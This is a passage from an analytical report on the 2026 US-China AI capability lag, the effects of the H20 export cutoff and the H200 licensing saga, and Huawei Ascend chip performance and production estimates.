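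CAISI responds to the charge of cherry-picking by saying it chose its overall set of tests for DeepSeek V4 in advance. That rules out choosing tests after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show that five equally weighted fields are the right summary of ability. A different set could easily change the estimated gap by a month or two.

### The gap in late 2026

The two strongest Chinese releases of the summer were Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which NIST dates to 14 August. British and American government testers jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). It was still ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's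 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

GLM-5.3 appears to have narrowed the gap in some areas. Z.ai said it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. That is a large improvement, but GLM-5.2 had been far behind, capturing 21 percent of the available goals on one test of such attacks, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

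On Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5 percent of tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29.5 percent and Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5 percent. Anthropic released those two models on 28 May and 9 June, which would make the lag only two to three months. A test designed by the model's developer probably gives the most flattering estimate.

Estimates covering more than one skill vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the lag at three to 12 months in a 2026 report. The report appeared in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Ahmed's upper estimate in late November was nine months. Ahmed named export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training models on a stronger model's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

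Other reports gave the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence measured it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. Converting either figure to months requires knowing how quickly the best models improve on the same measure.

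If the lag is measured as the time since American models reached the level of the best Chinese model, it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3 roughly matched the American level of early February 2026, so it was about five months behind when it came out. If no Chinese model had improved on it, the lag would have reached ten months by early December. GLM-5.3 probably shortens that, but American companies have also released stronger models since August. The evidence best fits a lag of six to nine months in early December 2026, and perhaps less for coding.

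All these figures leave out models that American laboratories have built but not released. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons, so public scores may understate their lead. Chinese companies hold models back too. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, although people could already use the model. The withheld American models are probably further ahead, so the gap between the two countries' in-house models is likely to be wider than the public one.

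### How Arena and the lag in months can both be right

The 39-point US lead on Arena in March 2026 is compatible with a lag of several months because the two figures are based on different tasks. Arena mostly tests everyday chat, while the estimates of the lag come from tests of harder work. Even within a single evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on questions with short answers but far behind when it had to rewrite a program or break into a system.

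A lag in months also doesn't measure the size of the difference in ability. A model eight months behind can do almost the same work if the best models are improving slowly, but even a few months can matter a great deal if they are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber skills, yet Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched ten weeks before GLM-5.2, achieved more than twice as many goals in the test of software attacks.

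## The H20 cutoff and whether it pushed China to Huawei

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia lost nearly all its Chinese sales of AI chips, and some Chinese developers later adapted their models to Huawei's chips. Critics of export controls often call this the clearest case of a restriction that backfired, because they think it gave Huawei China's chip market. But the cutoff lasted only about four months, and after it ended the Chinese government did much to keep American chips out.

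### The licence requirement

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the American limits of 2023, which dealt mainly with processing speed. The H20 is slow by that measure but has fast memory and fast links to other chips. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the American government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of them. The requirement also covered exports to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies with their headquarters or parent company in any of these places.

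The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The concern was the H20's fast connections, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Feith, who supported the cutoff, instead stresses the H20's memory, which makes the chip useful for running AI models on a large scale. The restriction also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

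Nvidia announced on 15 April that it would take a $5.5 billion charge, an accounting loss on chips and materials it had made or ordered but no longer expected to sell. Its shares fell 6 percent. The final charge was $4.5 billion, according to the quarterly results Nvidia (2025) published in May.

Neither figure measures the sales Nvidia lost. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter ending 27 April, before the requirement stopped sales, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Chinese customers were therefore ordering $7 billion to $8 billion of H20s a quarter, or around $30 billion a year. Some had probably ordered early because they expected a ban, so normal demand may have been lower.

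### The reversal in the summer of 2025

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the Trump administration reversed the H20 cutoff in July, three months after imposing it, and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security approved sales on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. The White House's AI Action Plan, also published in July, called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. Feith cites the plan to argue that the administration did not carry out its own policy.

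China's government was wary of the chips' return. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access.

The large orders never returned. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than 1 percent of what Chinese customers had been ready to buy in the quarter of the cutoff. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition inside China. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that the company was selling essentially no data-centre chips to China and expected no change in the next quarter. The government's 15 percent share of $50 million would have been $7.5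 million.

One of Kress's two reasons, stronger Chinese competitors, is what the backfire argument predicts. The other, geopolitics, could mean pressure from Beijing or buyers' fear of another American ban. A company that builds a data centre around one kind of chip needs to be able to buy more later, and Washington had just shown that it could end the supply overnight. The cutoff may therefore have put off customers for longer than the four months it was in force.

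### The offer of a better chip

By December 2025, eight months after blocking the H20, the American government was ready to sell China the much stronger H200. The H20 is a reduced version of that chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The change in policy followed an October summit between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to ABC News.

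Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 3 December to discuss export controls. Huang told reporters afterwards that he was unsure whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Trump announced that month that he would allow the sales in return for 25 percent of the proceeds.

The payment works as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, pays the 25 percent, and then sends them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and taxing the chips on import avoids that problem. The bureau's January 2026 rule then allowed officials to consider each application individually.

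Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they received hardly any H200s for months. Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). H200 revenue in China must therefore have been zero or close to it when the AI Index came out in April.

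### Beijing's import limits

The first substantial deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips came in August 2026, after the Chinese government began issuing import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Many were supposed to go to Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

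By early November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, a tenth of what the US had reportedly allowed.

The estimate of 600,000 stored chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, and an H200 costs many times as much. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high. Even a much smaller stockpile would show that getting American permission was no longer the main obstacle.

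| Quarter ending | Chip | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 10.4% |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | About 2% |

The last percentage uses the $108 billion of revenue that Nvidia forecast in August for the quarter. The forecast included no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, so the $2.4 billion was more than the company had planned for.

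Nvidia stopped the sales almost as soon as they had started. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and had left them out of its next forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits are one possible cause, but Washington had also changed its policy. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the US government had issued new export rules the day before Kress's announcement. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also described closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese business after the scandal that had led Huang to resign. It would be wrong to count the November halt as another Chinese refusal without more evidence.

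### How the backfire argument works

The argument that the cutoff pushed China to Huawei is that companies planning to buy billions of dollars of H20s every quarter needed other chips, and Huawei was the main domestic supplier. Huawei no longer had to compete with Nvidia for these customers, because they could not legally buy the chips Nvidia made for China.

Guaranteed customers give Huawei money to spend on better chips and more production, and they also do software work that helps later users. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have years of tools and experience built around it. Moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting parts of the program, finding new errors and restoring its speed. Few companies will do that work while they can buy Nvidia chips. Once many of them have done it, the next developer has better tools and can find more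 engineers who know Ascend.

The final step is lasting independence. Chinese companies that have learned to work with Ascend may not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifts every restriction. The United States would then lose both the revenue and the ability to cut off China's supply in a future crisis. Huawei could also sell the improved chips abroad.

Huang has made most of this case himself. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The same month, DeepSeek released its V4 model, adapted to Huawei's chips, which became the best-known example for the argument. In May Huang said that Huawei had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends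 Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that by early December he was arguing that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

Huang runs the company that would gain most from freer sales, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees and says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

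### Would Huawei have sold fewer chips without the cutoff?

The argument assumes that Huawei had chips to spare. If it was already selling every chip it could make, losing a competitor could not increase the number it sold. A simple formula shows why:

Huawei's sales = the smaller of *K* and (*D* − *N*)

Here *K* is the number of chips Huawei can make, *D* is the number that Chinese customers want from all suppliers, and *N* is the number they buy from Nvidia. The cutoff reduced *N* to zero.

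Suppose Chinese customers want 100 chips, Nvidia supplies 60 and Huawei can make 30. Huawei sells all 30, because customers still want 40 after buying from Nvidia. If Nvidia is banned, Huawei still sells only 30, and China's supply falls from 90 chips to 30. If Huawei could make 70, it would sell 40 before the ban and 70 after it. The backfire argument holds only if the ban raises Huawei's sales in this way.

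The formula leaves out other Chinese suppliers and treats all chips as equally good, but it shows what evidence is needed. Most of the evidence suggests that Huawei was limited by chip supply rather than demand. Chinese internet companies took H200s when Beijing let them, and AsiaOne reports that their need for computing power is growing. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese laboratories were short of compute. The argument therefore depends largely on how many usable chips Huawei can get made.

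Huang's statements conflict on this point. In May he said that China had "all the chips they need" and so did not need Nvidia's. On 3 December he said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that China, like every other global power, wanted access to the most sophisticated AI chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Part of his May remark was about national security, and a country can have enough chips for military purposes and still want better ones for business. But his broader claim that China did not need Nvidia's chips does not fit with companies there buying $2.4 billion of H200s in three months.

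A shortage of Huawei chips weakens the argument in the short run but doesn't refute it. With Nvidia gone, Huawei could charge more and so earn more from the same number of chips. Guaranteed demand could also persuade Huawei, its suppliers and the state to pay for new factories. Factories take years to plan, build and equip, so any that opened in 2025 were a response to earlier events. The H20 cutoff would affect production in 2027 or later, and only if Chinese firms could get the machines the new factories need.

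Software developers could respond sooner. They can start moving a model to Ascend within weeks, and the work remains useful after American chips return. DeepSeek V4 came out a year after the cutoff, which fits a move made in response. But DeepSeek already had reasons to prepare for losing access to Nvidia chips, since the H20 cutoff was the third in less than three years, after those of 2022 and 2023. Without evidence from inside the company, nobody can say how much of the work it would have done without the H20 cutoff.

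### China's own policy

China wanted to replace foreign chips long before it lost the H20. It set the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training large models in 2019, three years before the American controls on AI chips. Chan describes a "full-stack" policy, meaning that Beijing wants Chinese companies to be strong in every layer of AI, from chips to applications. That aim gives Beijing good reason to reserve part of the market for domestic chipmakers, whatever Washington does.

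Beijing's conduct in 2026 fits this explanation well. The United States was offering a chip far stronger than the H20, and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing let in only small numbers. One would expect this from a government trying to relieve the worst shortages without taking customers away from Huawei. If that was its aim, Beijing built much of the protected market that Huang warns about, and looser American rules would not have opened it.

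A good reply is that Beijing had the same long-term goal before April 2025, yet it allowed Chinese companies to buy billions of dollars of H20s every quarter. It began to obstruct purchases only after the United States had cut off the supply and then restored it. The cutoff may have convinced Chinese officials that they couldn't rely on American chips staying available. If so, the policy backfired, and Beijing's later refusals are part of the damage.

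This political explanation fits the dates better than the claim that customers simply switched suppliers, but other things changed at about the same time. In April 2025 the two countries also raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent, which gave Beijing another reason to distrust American suppliers and a motive to retaliate. Chinese chips were also improving, and officials may have planned to restrict the H20 as soon as they had a good alternative. The public record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because all of them predict falling purchases from the summer of 2025.

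The cutoff caused the turn to Huawei only if, without it, Beijing would have kept allowing large H20 purchases, Chinese companies would have kept choosing the H20 as Huawei's chips improved, and Huawei would have sold or invested less as a result. H20 sales before April 2025 support the first two conditions, at least for a while. Testing the third requires comparing Huawei's orders and investment plans from before and after the cutoff. A sharp increase in those plans that spring would support the argument that the cutoff caused the turn, but if Huawei had already planned the same expansion in early 2025, the cutoff changed little.

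The policy lesson also depends on what caused any backfire. If Beijing reacted to the sudden reversal, the lesson would be to avoid restricting a chip and then allowing sales again a few months later, not that the United States should never have restricted chips. Either a steady ban or steady sales would have avoided the reversal, and the H20 episode alone can't show which would have left China more dependent.

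### Market shares

In October 2025, Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The zero is consistent with Nvidia's accounts, which show almost no Chinese sales of data-centre chips in that quarter. The 95 percent is Nvidia's own estimate of its earlier share and does not describe the market just before the H20 cutoff. By then, Chinese suppliers had already had two and a half years of American controls in which to win customers.

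The figure of zero was also out of date a year later, after the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October 2026. James argued in August that the H200 had arrived too late and that Chinese-made chips were coming to dominate the market. The small import quotas support this argument as far as new purchases are concerned. Nvidia's accounts cannot show how the remaining sales were divided between Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu.

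A company's market share can also rise without any extra sales. If Nvidia sells 90 chips and Huawei sells 10, Huawei has a tenth of the market. If Nvidia then leaves and Huawei still sells 10, Huawei has the whole market, but Chinese customers get 90 fewer chips. Judging by shares alone, it would look as if Huawei had replaced Nvidia. Telling replacement from shortage requires knowing how much computing power Chinese companies bought in total, including smuggled chips.

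A supplier's share of new sales also differs from its share of the chips in use. Data centres still had the H20s they bought in 2024 after Nvidia's sales fell to zero, and a developer can train a model on old Nvidia chips and run it for customers on new Ascend ones. Chinese AI can therefore depend on American hardware for years after buyers switch almost entirely to Chinese chips.

### What Nvidia lost

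Another part of the backfire argument is that losing a large market could slow Nvidia's research and eventually shrink its lead, because the company pays for new designs out of its sales. The H20 cutoff was a large loss, since sales of that chip to China had made up about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

Growth elsewhere soon covered the loss. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $46.7 billion in the summer of 2025 to $96.2 billion a year later, with hardly any sales of AI chips to China. ABC News reports that manufacturers were struggling to meet worldwide demand and that high-bandwidth memory was in short supply. In those conditions, Nvidia can use the memory and factory time it doesn't need for China to make chips for other customers. The company would have earned more with sales to China, but there is little sign that the cutoff left it short of money for research. This could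 change if demand elsewhere fell.

Huang returned as chief executive before the end of November, and his testimony on 3 December was more cautious than his earlier interviews. He told the senators the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and the United States should have the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He did not mention Huawei. He said the government sets the policy on sales to China and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. By then, Congress was considering bills to restrict chip sales further. Even if those bills fail and Nvidia resumes shipments, the number of H200s that reach the mainland will depend on Beijing's import licences.

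## What Huawei's Ascend chips can do and how many can be made

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. The Ascends are good enough to run leading Chinese models for customers, but developers have had much more trouble training models on them. Compared with the H20s that China lost, Huawei's chips together offer more computing power but far less memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip fetches data from its memory.

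### How the chips compare

The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. A dash means the chip has no circuits designed for that format.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
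| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 |

These figures are theoretical maximums. The 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware, and most of the 950 figures come from Epoch AI. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processing silicon but have different memory. Buyers may get a slower version. Huawei sells a server with eight 950DTs that does 6,430 trillion FP8 operations a second, or about 800 trillion per chip. Each of those chips has 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB.

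### Why precision matters

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of a chip built for the smaller format and halves the memory the model takes up, but it reduces accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so developers have to adapt a model carefully before it works well at FP4. Training usually needs more bits than inference, because it makes many tiny adjustments that coarse rounding would wipe out.

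People can reach opposite conclusions about the 950PR depending on whether they compare chips at the same precision. At FP4 it does 2,000 trillion operations a second, almost the same as the H200 does at FP8, so comparing those two figures makes the chips look equal. At the same precision, the 950PR is half as fast as the H200 and the H100, which have the same processing speed. It also has about half the H100's memory bandwidth. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, was therefore right to tell senators in June that the 950PR lags the H100.

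The 950PR could match the H200's arithmetic speed on a model that does all its calculations in FP4, because the H200 would have to use FP8. Much of DeepSeek V4 is stored in FP4, but the model multiplies those FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, notes that this is no faster on existing hardware than using FP8 for both. V4 therefore saves memory but gains no speed from the 950PR's FP4 circuits.

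Huawei also claims that the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, is 2.87 times as fast as the H20. This is probably correct for FP16. Tom's Hardware objected that nobody can verify the claim, since Huawei's headline speed for the card is in FP4, which the H20 doesn't support. But the 950DTs in Huawei's server, which have the same FP4 speed as the Atlas 350, do 425 trillion operations a second at FP16, 2.87 times the H20's 148 trillion. The claim leaves out memory bandwidth, which is 1.4 terabytes a second for the Atlas 350, about a third of the H20's 4.0.

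### Why inference is easier than training

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the parts of the model it needs again for each token. Bandwidth then sets a ceiling on speed:

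maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / data fetched per token

If each token requires fetching 20 GB of data from memory, a 950PR can generate at most 80 tokens a second, compared with 200 for an H20 and 240 for an H200. Serving many users at once raises all three limits because the users share each fetch, but the 950PR remains far slower.

Epoch AI explains that Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work that needs more bandwidth. A data centre can use both, passing each request from one to the other. The 950DT could replace the H20 at either stage because it has the same bandwidth and more than three times the speed. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

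In training, one slow chip or link holds up all the others working on the same model. The chips must also store the data used to adjust the model, which takes up much more memory than the model alone. Inference can run on small groups of chips, and a fault in one group affects only its users.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports how much speed Ascend 910C chips lost when a cluster of them was used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro further. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips and Huawei took part in the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. With publicly available software settings, the chips did useful calculations at only 11.67 percent of their theoretical speed. Communication between chips took up 52.2 percent of the processing time the team recorded. V4's method of picking out the relevant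 parts of a long text also slowed training, because the chips' arithmetic units sat mostly idle while the chips collected scattered data.

The team raised the useful share of each 910C's computing capacity to 34.22 percent by dividing the work differently and rewriting low-level programs. This increased each chip's useful operations from 93 trillion to about 274 trillion a second. So a good part of the Ascend's weakness was in the software, and skilled engineers could fix it with Huawei's help, though most developers get less of that help.

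This was post-training, the refinement of a model that already exists. Pre-training, which builds the model from raw text, takes much more compute. A common rule of thumb gives the amount:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. 10,000 Ascend 910Cs could do this in about 41 days at the improved rate, or four months at the original rate. Huawei makes enough chips for such a run, but the cluster has to sustain its efficiency for weeks, and the developer needs more chips to run experiments and serve customers.

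According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although the 910C's theoretical FP16 speed is about 80 percent of the H100's.

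### Linking many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. Each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's speed, but the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that the Huawei system has almost double the FP16-class computing power of the NVL72 and 3.6 times the memory.

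Huawei's CloudMatrix system takes up 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system takes up one. A buyer must pay for and house five times as many chips, along with the optical links between racks. Using more chips helps make up for their slower speed, but it worsens a chip shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

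Huawei's newest server also needs about 3.3 times as much power as Nvidia's DGX H100, whose chips were first sold in 2022, to do the same arithmetic. The Huawei server has eight 950DTs, draws up to 14.5 kilowatts and does 3,400 trillion FP16 operations a second. The DGX H100 also has eight chips, but draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and does about 7,900 trillion. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use raises costs more than it limits growth. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes large clusters as an expensive but workable way to train models and a much less effective way to make inference cheap.

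Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. Each computing cabinet holds 64 chips and has a 100-kilowatt power supply, so the 128 computing cabinets could draw up to 12.8 megawatts. At FP8, the system's theoretical speed would equal that of about 1,800 B300s.

Such a large system cannot give every chip a fast path to every other. Neighbouring chips have direct links, but data going further passes through shared connections that may be congested. Epoch AI thinks the design could suit models like V4, which consist of many separate "expert" networks and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip has to store less. The design works well only if the software keeps most traffic local, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge whether it does.

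More parts also mean more failures. If each chip, together with its links, fails once in five years on average, a system of 72 chips would have a failure about every 25 days, one of 384 chips every five days, and one of 8,192 chips every five hours. Huawei has added spare optical paths and links that recover automatically, which should stop many faults from interrupting work. Public data on how often its large systems fail would be better evidence of their reliability than the specifications are.

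### What limits production

SMIC makes Huawei's newest chips on a 7-nanometre process, a name for a generation of technology rather than the size of any part. The best version of this process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030, because export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines.

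Some of each wafer is wasted. A single flaw can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If flaws are spread evenly, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

Here *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of flaws per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same rate of flaws, 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, since each measures about 665 square millimetres. The 950's dies measure about 400 square millimetres, and 35 percent would work.

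The 70 percent is an assumption, and neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its real yields. Chipmakers can also switch off the faulty section of a flawed die and sell it as a slower model, which may be why the 950DTs in Huawei's server are about a fifth slower than the best version. But the example shows why Huawei would choose smaller dies, even though this made the 950 slower than the 910C at FP16. The Council on Foreign Relations saw this drop in speed in Huawei's published plans as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble. Epoch AI thinks low yield is the likely reason.

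Past production figures overstate how many Ascend chips SMIC can make, because TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two dies, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million chips.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Chinese firms collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei is getting round the shortage:

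| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. They account for more than 40 percent of the computing power because most are 910Cs, which Epoch AI rates above the 950. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products.

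Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. That figure excludes chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR. Counting the 950PRs along with the 950DTs that use Chinese memory gives about 2 percent in 2026. Huawei's published plans include no similar low-bandwidth chips after the 950PR, but the company could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

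### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The Council on Foreign Relations collected the first three estimates in this table.

| Year | Source of the estimate | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 for all of China |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 |
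| 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | 400,000, with a high case of 800,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations | 1 million, with a high case of 2 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million |

The Council called 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, but Epoch AI later used that number as its central estimate. Analysts had apparently underestimated how much foreign memory Huawei could get. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PR chips, which supports part of Epoch AI's figure.

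Feith cites a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. Epoch AI's estimate converts to about 390,000 B300s at FP8. The choice of precision may explain part of the difference, since a B300 is equivalent to 4.5 Ascend 950s at FP8 but 6.75 at FP4.

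### Huawei's output against Nvidia's and the lost H20s

Chip counts are misleading when the chips differ so much, so Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s with the same theoretical speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8:

- 1,070,000 Ascend 950s × 0.5 = 535,000
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs × 0.8 = 344,000

Huawei's total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, 26 times as many. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, its output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

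The same method shows that Huawei's computing power is growing more slowly than its chip count. If all 800,000 chips in 2025 had been 910Cs, they would have been worth 640,000 H100s. Output in 2026 would then rise 88 percent in chips but only 37 percent in computing power. The true increase in computing power is somewhat larger, because some of the 2025 chips were weaker 910Bs.

The right standard for judging whether Huawei can replace the H20 is Chinese demand for that chip, not Nvidia's total output. Before the April 2025 cutoff, Chinese customers were ordering H20s at a rate of about $30 billion a year. Nvidia does not publish the price, but at an assumed $12,000 each, that would be 2.5 million chips a year.

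| | Chips | Computing power in H100s (FP16 or FP8) | Total memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s lost in a year | 2.5 million | 370,000 | 10 million |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.9 million |

Together, Huawei's chips have more than twice the computing power of the H20s China lost, but only about 40 percent of their bandwidth. They can more than replace the H20s for processing prompts but fall well short for generating answers. Even if normal demand were only half as high, Huawei's chips would still provide less bandwidth than China lost.

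This comparison overstates how much Huawei made up for the lost H20s, because it counts every Ascend as a replacement, including those Huawei would have sold anyway. But it also leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers. The large shortfall in bandwidth is still strong evidence that the H20 cutoff made inference hardware scarcer in China.

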